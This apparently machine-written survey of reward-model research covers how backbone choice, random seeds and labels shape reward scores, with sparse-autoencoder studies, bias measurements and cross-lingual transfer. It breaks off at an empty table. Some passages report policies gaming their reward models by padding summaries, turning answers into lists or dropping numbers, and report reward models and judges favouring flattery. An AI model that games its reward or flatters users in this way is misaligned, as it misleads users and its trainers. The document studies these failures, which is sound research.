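The 2026 paper replaced single words like "love" and "freedom" with lists of agency and communion words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. Christian and colleagues put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst.

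When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a reward model scores one group of words highly whatever the question.

The difference had a Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher family is higher than a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal.

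The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for a policy trained to maximize the score. The top ten tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they leaned toward agency only relative to Gemma's.

A second word list covers five moral themes. When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher for both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

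### The same pattern in the language models' probabilities

The ten reward models also differed in size, training data and method, so Christian and colleagues looked for the pattern in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies, by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal, so instruction tuning did not create it.

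They also compared the two models over the whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log(q/p) has the same form as the score of an implicit reward model, but here it compares two companies' networks. Training Gemma with log(q/p) as the reward would turn it into Llama.

The raw ratio is a poor guide because of tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. A token that goes from 1% to 30% gets only 3.4, although the second difference is the only one a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

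mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

The token that goes from 1% to 30% now scores 0.53, and the other scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and used the measure to compare it with the original model. The ten words had the highest scores. Some of the seven other measures they tried missed at least one of the ten.

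In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 tokens the models share, and "Love" scored second to last, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold type. When the comparison was repeated for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap mostly grew with model size. This could be because larger models differ more in values, or just because they put more of their probability on a single answer, which increases a weighted score even if the order of the answers stays the same.

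With only two model families, the reward models and the language models would lean the same way by chance half the time. The extreme positions of "Freedom" and "Love" are harder to explain by chance, although both are obvious answers to this question.

It is also unclear how the preference gets from the pretrained model's predictions to the reward model's scores. A reward model has no unembedding matrix, and it reads the word "love" instead of predicting it. The labels might raise a word's score when its hidden states are similar to those of the answers raters prefer. If raters choose warm and supportive answers, and "love" is closer to such answers in Gemma's hidden states than in Llama's, the same labels would raise its score more in a reward model built on Gemma. Nobody has tested this, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

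### Training on identical labels

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained both on the same labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings, making two passes over the data and using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The data was either 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork. In the Skywork runs, they saved the reward model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each saved copy.

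The gap between the two Skywork models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The labels moved the two models toward each other. The Gemma model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

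| Backbones | Preference pairs | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified-Feedback) | Remains |
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrows early, then stays open |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 (Unified-Feedback) | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Stays open |
| Gemma and Llama, regularized | 632,000, then Skywork | Still wide |

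The number of labels mattered, but their source made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap. Because every run made two passes over its data, more pairs also meant more training steps, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to about 13,000 for the largest. The long flat stretch in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps alone don't help much.

The figure of 100,000 does not hold for other backbones. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma model did. During training on the Skywork labels, the gap between it and the Llama model did not narrow and may have widened. After training on 106,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, it still differed from both the Gemma and the Llama model.

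The regularized reward models in the last row are existing models that use the method of Yang and colleagues. One would expect the wide gap if that method preserves a backbone's biases, but these models also differ from the others in their data and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularization.

All these results concern one-word answers, while a policy writes whole paragraphs. The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring answers of two and three tokens and found similar patterns, but it used a single Gemma-based model, so that search can't show whether the families also differ on longer text. The backbones in the training runs had only 2 to 3 billion weights. They were trained with LoRA, which limits how much the labels can change them, so full fine-tuning might close the gap sooner. Christian and colleagues tracked only agency and communion during training, and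 gaps in other values could take more or fewer labels to close. They also did not train a policy, so the effect on a finished assistant is inferred from the top-scoring words.

### Five pretraining runs, twenty-five reward models

Gemma and Llama differ in training text, architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning, and the experiments so far don't show which of these matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined each copy's initial weights and the sample of web text it was trained on. None was instruction-tuned.

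They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. One task used the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and another used Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. The table shows ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, with the standard deviation across the 25 models. It also shows how often two reward models ranked the same answer highest among 16 generated by a policy.

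| Task | Weights | Ranking accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining run | Same pick, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

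The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Two from the same run agreed more often than that pair did. Picking at random, two models would agree 6% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure produces models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data.

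Their averages allow a rough estimate of how much each seed matters. When a reward model with 3 billion weights picks the best of 64 summaries, it scores its pick 2.21 points above the average summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run score that pick 1.96 points above average, and those from other runs score it 1.68 points above. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the correlation between two reward models' scores is 0.89 (1.96/2.21) when they share a pretraining run and 0.76 (1.68/2.21) when they don't. About 76% of the variance in scores would then be common to all 25 models, 13% would depend on the pretraining seed, and 11% on the fine-tuning seed. The ratios are nearly the same for the best of 2 summaries, as these assumptions predict.

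By the same calculation, across both tasks and all three sizes, the pretraining seed accounts for 8% to 19% of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for 6% to 12%. Chance differences in pretraining usually matter more than chance differences in preference training, though not by a wide margin. Most of the ranking comes from the labels, the source of the pretraining text and the architecture, which all 25 models share.

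Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to write summaries, and regularly had all the reward models rank the new ones. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for policy drift was weak. Agreement was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss allows each model's scores to shift by a different amount for each prompt, so to make the scores comparable, they added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

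When a single reward model with 3 billion weights picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five such models raised this to 87.3% when they came from one pretraining run and to 90.0% when they came from different runs. A larger T5 reward model judged the summaries. It had learned from the same labels and may share some of the errors, so PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those labels, also judged them. The ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgments also showed more overoptimization in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

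Some errors remained even in ensembles from different pretraining runs, because all five members made them. Policies trained for helpfulness began to format about half of their answers as lists. Policies trained on the summary labels doubled the length of their summaries and of the passages they copied from the source. In a third task, where the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

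The labels explain some of this. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated that preference. The lists are harder to explain, since about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. The reward models may have learned something that correlates with lists in the labels, or all five copies of T5 may have learned a similar association from the same kind of web text. Changing only the seed can't distinguish between these explanations.

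Christian and colleagues found possible signs of shared errors in newer reward models. In most of the ten models, more frequent English words got higher scores, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. They suspect that this comes from pretraining, which trains a network to expect common words. They also had the reward models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The reward models' rankings were more similar to each other than to the ranking by the visitors, who are not a representative sample of humanity. The average Kendall correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. The visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320.

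In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five newer, stronger reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and overconfidence persist.

### Which backbones make accurate reward models

The choice of backbone also affects how well a reward model predicts preferences. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion weights. They used the same small preference dataset throughout and tuned the learning rate for each model. In each of three size groups, the best backbone scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model, the usual choice at the time. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models did consistently well.

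Training 40 reward models to find the best backbone takes a lot of compute, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for ways to predict the result. Scores on several ordinary language-model benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But the models at the top of any single benchmark were often not the best backbones. A formula that combined four benchmarks with the number of weights identified the top five to ten more reliably.

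Adding an estimate of each model's pretraining data reduced the formula's average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. The estimate is based on the probability that each model assigns to documents such as code, books and Wikipedia articles. That probability depends on how capable the model is as well as on its pretraining data, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the mix of pretraining text matters.

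A smaller comparison shows how much "base model" effects depend on training after pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and on several versions that other developers had trained further. Three of these versions are successive stages of Tulu 3, an open chat model. The table gives the reward models' ranking accuracy on RewardBench.

| Backbone | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
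|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Final Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |

Pretraining and the small set of labels were enough for easy chat pairs. On safety, the same labels produced a reward model that scored 20 points higher when the backbone had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers. Much of what a "pretrained" backbone contributes to safety judgments may therefore come from that fine-tuning. The later stages of Tulu 3's training made the model a slightly worse backbone, and Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training for human preferences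 slightly degrades other abilities.

*RewardBench 2* also reports controlled runs that varied both the backbone and the labels, which came from Skywork and the Tulu project. On mathematics, the backbone mattered far more than the labels. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is itself good at mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times its size, and neither set of labels had a clear advantage. The labels made a visible difference on other skills, with Skywork's helping most with safety and with recognizing answers that stay on topic, and Tulu's helping most with factual accuracy.

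### Why equal accuracy can hide different values

Suppose a reward model r fits the labels well, and add any function d to its score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + d(x, y)

If d has the same value for both answers in every labeled pair, then r′ predicts the labels exactly as well as r does. For answers outside the labeled pairs, d can take any value. So when the labels don't compare the kinds of answer in question, they don't fully determine the reward, and the result depends on the starting network and on chance in training.

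Ordinary preference data probably contains few pairs of equally good answers in which one appeals to freedom and the other to love. Benchmarks have the same gap. Suppose 30 of the roughly 3,000 pairs in RewardBench differed in this way, and one reward model always scored the freedom answer higher while another always scored the love answer higher. The models would disagree about all 30 pairs, but their accuracy would differ by at most one percentage point. Their accuracy would not differ at all if the freedom answer were labeled as better in half of the 30 pairs.

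Reinforcement learning can amplify a small difference of this kind. When many answers are about equally helpful, d determines which of them scores highest, and the policy learns to write that one. Two policies could then give quite different advice about, say, whether to leave a secure job, although their reward models have the same benchmark score.

Studies of trained policies confirm that accuracy is an incomplete guide to policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks use a fixed set of prompts and answers, but during training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts.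 In experiments from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was negatively correlated with policy quality, and accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a much better predictor.

Benchmark accuracy is more useful on tasks where answers are right or wrong, because the benchmark and the eventual use have the same criterion for a good answer. Across 113 reward models, the average score on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers, on tasks that were mostly mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions.

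The same benchmark includes a small test of how reward models treat equally good answers. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring "red" over "green". The reward model with the highest overall score, 84.1%, got 81.2% on this part, while two language models trained as judges got about 90%. A similar test for values would need sets of answers that people consider equally good but appeal to different values, such as independence and family.

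## Which features trained reward models reward

Comparing reward models built on different backbones shows what the preference labels don't determine. To find what the labels do determine, researchers can look inside a trained reward model for the properties of an answer that raise or lower its score, then check whether the labels favored those properties.

### Finding a feature and testing it

A single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning, because the network spreads each property over many numbers. To separate the properties, researchers again use sparse autoencoders, which split the hidden state h into a few directions from a large dictionary. In one common version,

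z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc turns h into tens of thousands of feature activations, and TopK keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features to give ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as it can and requires no preference labels. Researchers find out what a feature tracks by reading the texts that activate it most.

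Researchers may misinterpret a feature, so they test their interpretation. In ablation, they remove one feature's direction from the hidden state, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the score. They can also edit the text, for example by adding an apology. An edit shows the full effect of a property but usually changes something else too, such as length. Ablation changes only one direction, so it misses any others that track the same property. Another method takes less compute and calculates how much each part of the network contributes directly to the score, but *reward-lens* reports that these contributions did not predict causal importance in two production reward models.

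### Thanks, apologies and web addresses

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) applied both tests to a reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, and trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs used sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each for six of the model's layers. Riggs then took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, used a quick approximation to pick the 300 features most likely to matter, and ablated those features one at a time.

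Features for thanks, for apologies and for agreeing with the user raised the reward score. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered it. In one pair of replies, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the chosen reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected reply's score unchanged.

Edits to the text confirmed many of these effects. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did adding that the user was right and the assistant wrong. The second edit also raised scores on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the blue whale and the number of planets. A made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. However, Riggs found no edits that worked for the features that seemed to track famous names and films.

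Ablation did not explain all of the effects. Removing three features for apology and agreement lowered the scores of the edited answers, but not to their original level. Removing five features for parts of web addresses also left a gap between the original and edited scores. One reason is that an autoencoder can split a property into several features. Riggs found one feature for repeated text and another for the punctuation after it, and removing both mostly closed the gap in one example.

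The study looked for striking cases by using the pairs with the most extreme score gaps, so it gives a one-sided picture of the reward model. Riggs notes that many other features looked sensible, such as those for correct grammar and staying on topic.

Riggs also wrote that most features are already learned in pretraining, and called this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". It is plausible for the features that detect thanks and web addresses, which a language model has to recognize to predict what comes next. But the study did not compare the reward model with the original GPT-J, so it could not test the hypothesis.

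### Counting in the training data

A commenter on the study counted how often two of the penalized strings appeared in only one of the two answers in HH-RLHF's training pairs:

| String | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

The counts show that the penalty on web addresses comes from the labels. If nothing else differed between the answers in those 1,139 pairs, a penalty of ln(940/199), or about 1.6 points, would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. The raters may have had good reason to penalize web addresses, since language models often made them up.

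For "I don't know", the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.3 points, much less than the 1.2 points that ablation recovered in the example above. That example was one of the most affected, so the typical effect may be smaller. The phrase also tends to appear in unhelpful answers, which raters would reject however they were worded.

### Biases stronger than the labels suggest

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how people and reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these properties, then rewrite each result as a plain version for comparison. People judged 100 pairs for each property, and four reward models trained on the Skywork labels scored them. On average, the properties had a correlation of −0.12 with the people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'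 choices.

Among 2,500 Skywork training pairs examined, the answer with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The labels are therefore a clear source of the reward models' preference for lists. This preference matched the new human judgments fairly well, disagreeing on about 15% of pairs.

When only one answer used jargon, however, that answer was chosen just 54.4% of the time, which would justify a bonus of less than 0.2 points. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human judges on more than half of the jargon pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can amplify slight patterns in the labels. The earlier example of a head that learned to reward length shows one way this can happen.

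They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as prompted judges. These models picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models favored flattery no more than people did. The judges had no reward head trained on the Skywork labels, so their bias must have another source. It may come from pretraining, but it may also come from their developers' own preference training.

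Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the biases by training the reward models further with added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated property. Average disagreement with the human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattery less than people did and the further training widened the gap.

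Extra length can raise an answer's score with some reward models and lower it with others. Fein and colleagues compared incorrect solutions to math problems with correct solutions that were either of ordinary length or padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, did no better than chance when the correct solution was of ordinary length but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the preference data to remove a bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected. These reward models also have different backbones, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

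The penalty for expressing uncertainty has been more persistent. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

### Changing the labels and keeping the backbone

A cleaner test is to change only the labels. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting from instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify 32 features related to safety, then used those features to find the pairs in which the chosen answer was most clearly safer. They reversed the labels of some of these pairs and trained new reward models from the same Llama models. The table gives the smaller model's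 ranking accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5%, selected by safety features | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 5%, selected by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| 5%, selected at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |

Reversing about 500 labels lowered the safety score by 9 points and the chat score hardly at all. The texts and the backbone were the same in every row, so the drop came from the labels, apart from chance in training. Even with 5% of the labels reversed, the reward model still usually preferred the safe answer, presumably because the remaining labels marked safe answers as better.

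*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete change of sign between two reward models that the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on DeBERTa. One had learned from three datasets of summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions, and the other from these and HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo tag the replies in HH-RLHF with 19 properties, then used a regression comparing replies to the same prompt to estimate how much each property added to the score.

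The additional data reversed the effect of harmlessness, which lowered a reply's score by 0.85 points in the first reward model and raised it by 2.09 in the second. It also reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. However, the regression describes properties of the text and does not show which internal features the network used.

The second reward model still gave the rejected reply a higher score on 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, including 8% of pairs that the first reward model had ranked correctly. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but some of the labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with it, and on 86% of the pairs where both agreed with it. The three models may also share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the raters'. Either way, when a reward model's ranking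 contradicts a label, the ranking may reflect a pattern learned from the rest of the data or from pretraining.

### What the hidden states hold and what the head uses

A reward model may represent a property that doesn't affect its score. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model represents six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains linear classifiers on the last hidden state to recognize each property.

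On the easier version of the benchmark, one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for that backbone's baseline. The largest difference was in harmlessness (90.9% compared with 80.4%), and the other properties differed by 2 to 5 points. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as trained on preference data too, so these figures don't compare a model before and after reward training.

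Some of the high scores may also be uninformative. Five of the sixteen models in the main comparison scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if 90.9% of the test answers belonged to one class and the classifier always picked that class.

Huo and colleagues tested four layers in two of the reward models and found the last one the easiest to read. Li, Fan and colleagues studied frozen backbones and found that the best layer was below the top. This difference is consistent with reward training moving information to where the head can use it, but the two studies used different models and tests.

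Researchers can also change what the head uses without retraining. Suppose p is a direction of length 1 that tracks verbosity. Fein and colleagues find such a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of concise correct answers from that of verbose ones. They then remove the direction from the hidden state before the head reads it. Because the head is linear, this is the same as editing the head:

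w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

The edit reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answer options, with little loss of accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. It did not work well for sycophancy or for some reward models' preference for the style of particular language models. So a property does not always affect the score through a single direction.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar edit with adjustable strength. The method prepares corrections for properties such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It then selects which ones to apply to a new dataset based on the answers and their original scores, without using labels for which answers people preferred. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models on three benchmarks designed to reveal biases.

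| Benchmark | Original head | Edited head |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

As with ArmoRM, the hidden states must already have contained the information behind the better rankings. The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, only brought the average up to chance. The edit removed much of the influence of style there, but on average the reward models still could not identify the better answer.

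The edits also affected policies trained with the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B once with an original reward model and once with an edited one. A language model gave the policy trained with the edited model a sycophancy score of 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the other, and rated the quality of their answers almost the same. *HARVE* (2026), an earlier method that also edits only the head, works better when it removes several directions together than when it removes parts of them separately.

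### Features from one source, weights from another

In all of these reward models, training on preference labels had changed the hidden states before anyone looked for features in them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learned the features before training on preference labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3 models on general web text, froze its encoder and placed it in the middle of a reward model. A linear head then learned one weight per feature from the Skywork preference labels.

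The head gave positive weights to features for calculations, programming and ethical considerations, and negative weights to features for insults and harmful advice. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed. The features existed before the preference training, and the labels determined their weights. SparseRM, by Liu and colleagues, similarly uses features from an ordinary chat model, including one for untrue remarks.

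Freezing the encoder does not completely separate what the labels contribute from what pretraining contributes, because preference training also changed the layers below it. A feature could therefore start to respond to different texts, and GPT-4o described the features only after this training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score on *RewardBench 2* fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The reward model thus kept much of its performance without the pretrained dictionary, probably because training the lower layers compensated.

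The overall sign of the score comes from the labels even when the whole network is trained. Suppose the head starts at zero, and compare two training runs that are identical except that every label is reversed in the second. The losses are related by

−log σ(w · (h₊ − h₋)) = −log σ((−w) · (h₋ − h₊))

The second run therefore has the same loss as the first if its head is −w. Both runs change the backbone in exactly the same way at every step and end with opposite heads. If training created a feature for rudeness, the same feature would appear in a reward model that rewards rudeness and in one that penalizes it. The match is only approximate if the head starts at small random values.

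Whether a property makes a reply better can depend on context, so one weight for each property is not enough. For example, refusing is right when a request is dangerous but unhelpful when the request is harmless. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked at simple properties of HH-RLHF replies such as length, refusal and toxicity. Each had only a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced preference learning.

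A linear head cannot multiply two features, so the backbone has to provide a feature for any combination that the head rewards, such as refusing a dangerous request. The "No problem" feature in Riggs's study is one example, since it became active only after a "Thank you". Pretraining could easily have produced this feature, because it helps to predict conversations. Reward training is more likely to create features for combinations that matter for rating answers but not for predicting text.

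### How to show that reward training created a feature

The direct test of whether reward training created a feature is to run the same texts through the same layers of the backbone before and after training. If it did, a probe should find the feature only after training. The search in the original network has to cover every layer and include nonlinear probes, because training may only have moved an existing feature or made it easier to read. Ablating the feature in the trained reward model should then change the score.

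The experiment also needs a control, because additional training on the texts could create the feature regardless of the labels. One option is to fine-tune a second copy of the backbone on the same pairs with random labels. Reversed labels would not work, because a reward model trained on them develops the same features.

Researchers can also search for new features without a candidate in mind. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once, with a shared dictionary in which each feature has one direction per network. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the original network, the feature may be new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites similar earlier comparisons, between base models and their fine-tuned versions, that revealed mechanisms behind harmful behavior.

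However, crosscoders can miss new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests several versions on ten models fine-tuned to show specific behaviors. Its new version found a relevant feature in all ten models, while the older versions did so in at most six. If a standard crosscoder finds no new features, that is therefore weak evidence that reward training created none.

None of the reward-model studies above compared a reward model's features with those of its backbone before any preference training, so Riggs's hypothesis remains untested. Revel and colleagues compared two stages of training, but their earlier model had already learned from preference labels.

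## Transfer to languages and domains the labels did not cover

If a reward model trained only on English preference labels ranks Korean answers well, its backbone must have learned to process Korean in pretraining and must represent some property of the answers similarly in both languages. This is true whether the backbone is frozen or fully fine-tuned. The shared property could be a concept such as helpfulness or a cue such as length.

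Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer's hidden state is a sum h = m + c, where m depends only on the answer's meaning and c only on its language. Two Korean answers share the same c, so the gap between their scores is

w · (m₁ + c) − w · (m₂ + c) = w · (m₁ − m₂)

The same two answers in English would have the same gap, so the ranking transfers. The scores themselves may change, because each Korean score differs from its English counterpart by w · (c_Korean − c_English), and labels that only compare English answers with each other do not constrain this number to be zero.

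### Reward models from another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such transfer in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a separate reward model for each of several languages and used each one to improve policies in all of them. For summaries, they had labels in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and they built on mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion weights. Raters had judged each summary on its own as good or bad, so they trained these reward models as ordinary classifiers. For dialog, they had preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian, and they trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

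The researchers either trained the policy with PPO or had the reward model pick the best of 64 answers. Native or advanced speakers then compared the new answers with answers from the same policy before PPO or selection. The table shows how often they preferred the new ones.

| Language of the labels | English summaries, PPO | Spanish summaries, PPO | English dialog, best of 64 | Spanish dialog, best of 64 |
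|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% | – | – |
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% | – | – |

Every reward model helped in the other language, though the English one barely helped with Spanish dialog. For summaries, eight of the ten reward models trained on another language even beat the one trained on the target language. No single win is convincing, because each figure for summaries comes from 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 6 points. However, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 judged many more summaries and found a similar pattern. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, both judges preferred the English reward model's picks to those of the target-language model in all five other languages. The English model was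 also trained on more labels, about 14,000 compared with about 8,000 for each of the others.

In the other five languages, the English reward model correctly predicted the raters' judgments for 66.7% of summaries on average, compared with 70.7% for the native models and 59.0% for always guessing the more common label. Wu and colleagues suggest that a native reward model can learn to favor particular words, which a policy writing in that language can exploit. A policy writing in another language rarely produces those words. The evidence for this is weak, because a formula that only counted words accounted for 65% of the variance in scores when reward models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another.

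### English labels against translated labels

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made another early, more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model per language on each of two instruction-tuned backbones with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The table shows average accuracy on a translated RewardBench.

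| Test language | Llama, labels in that language | Llama, English labels | Qwen, labels in that language | Qwen, English labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
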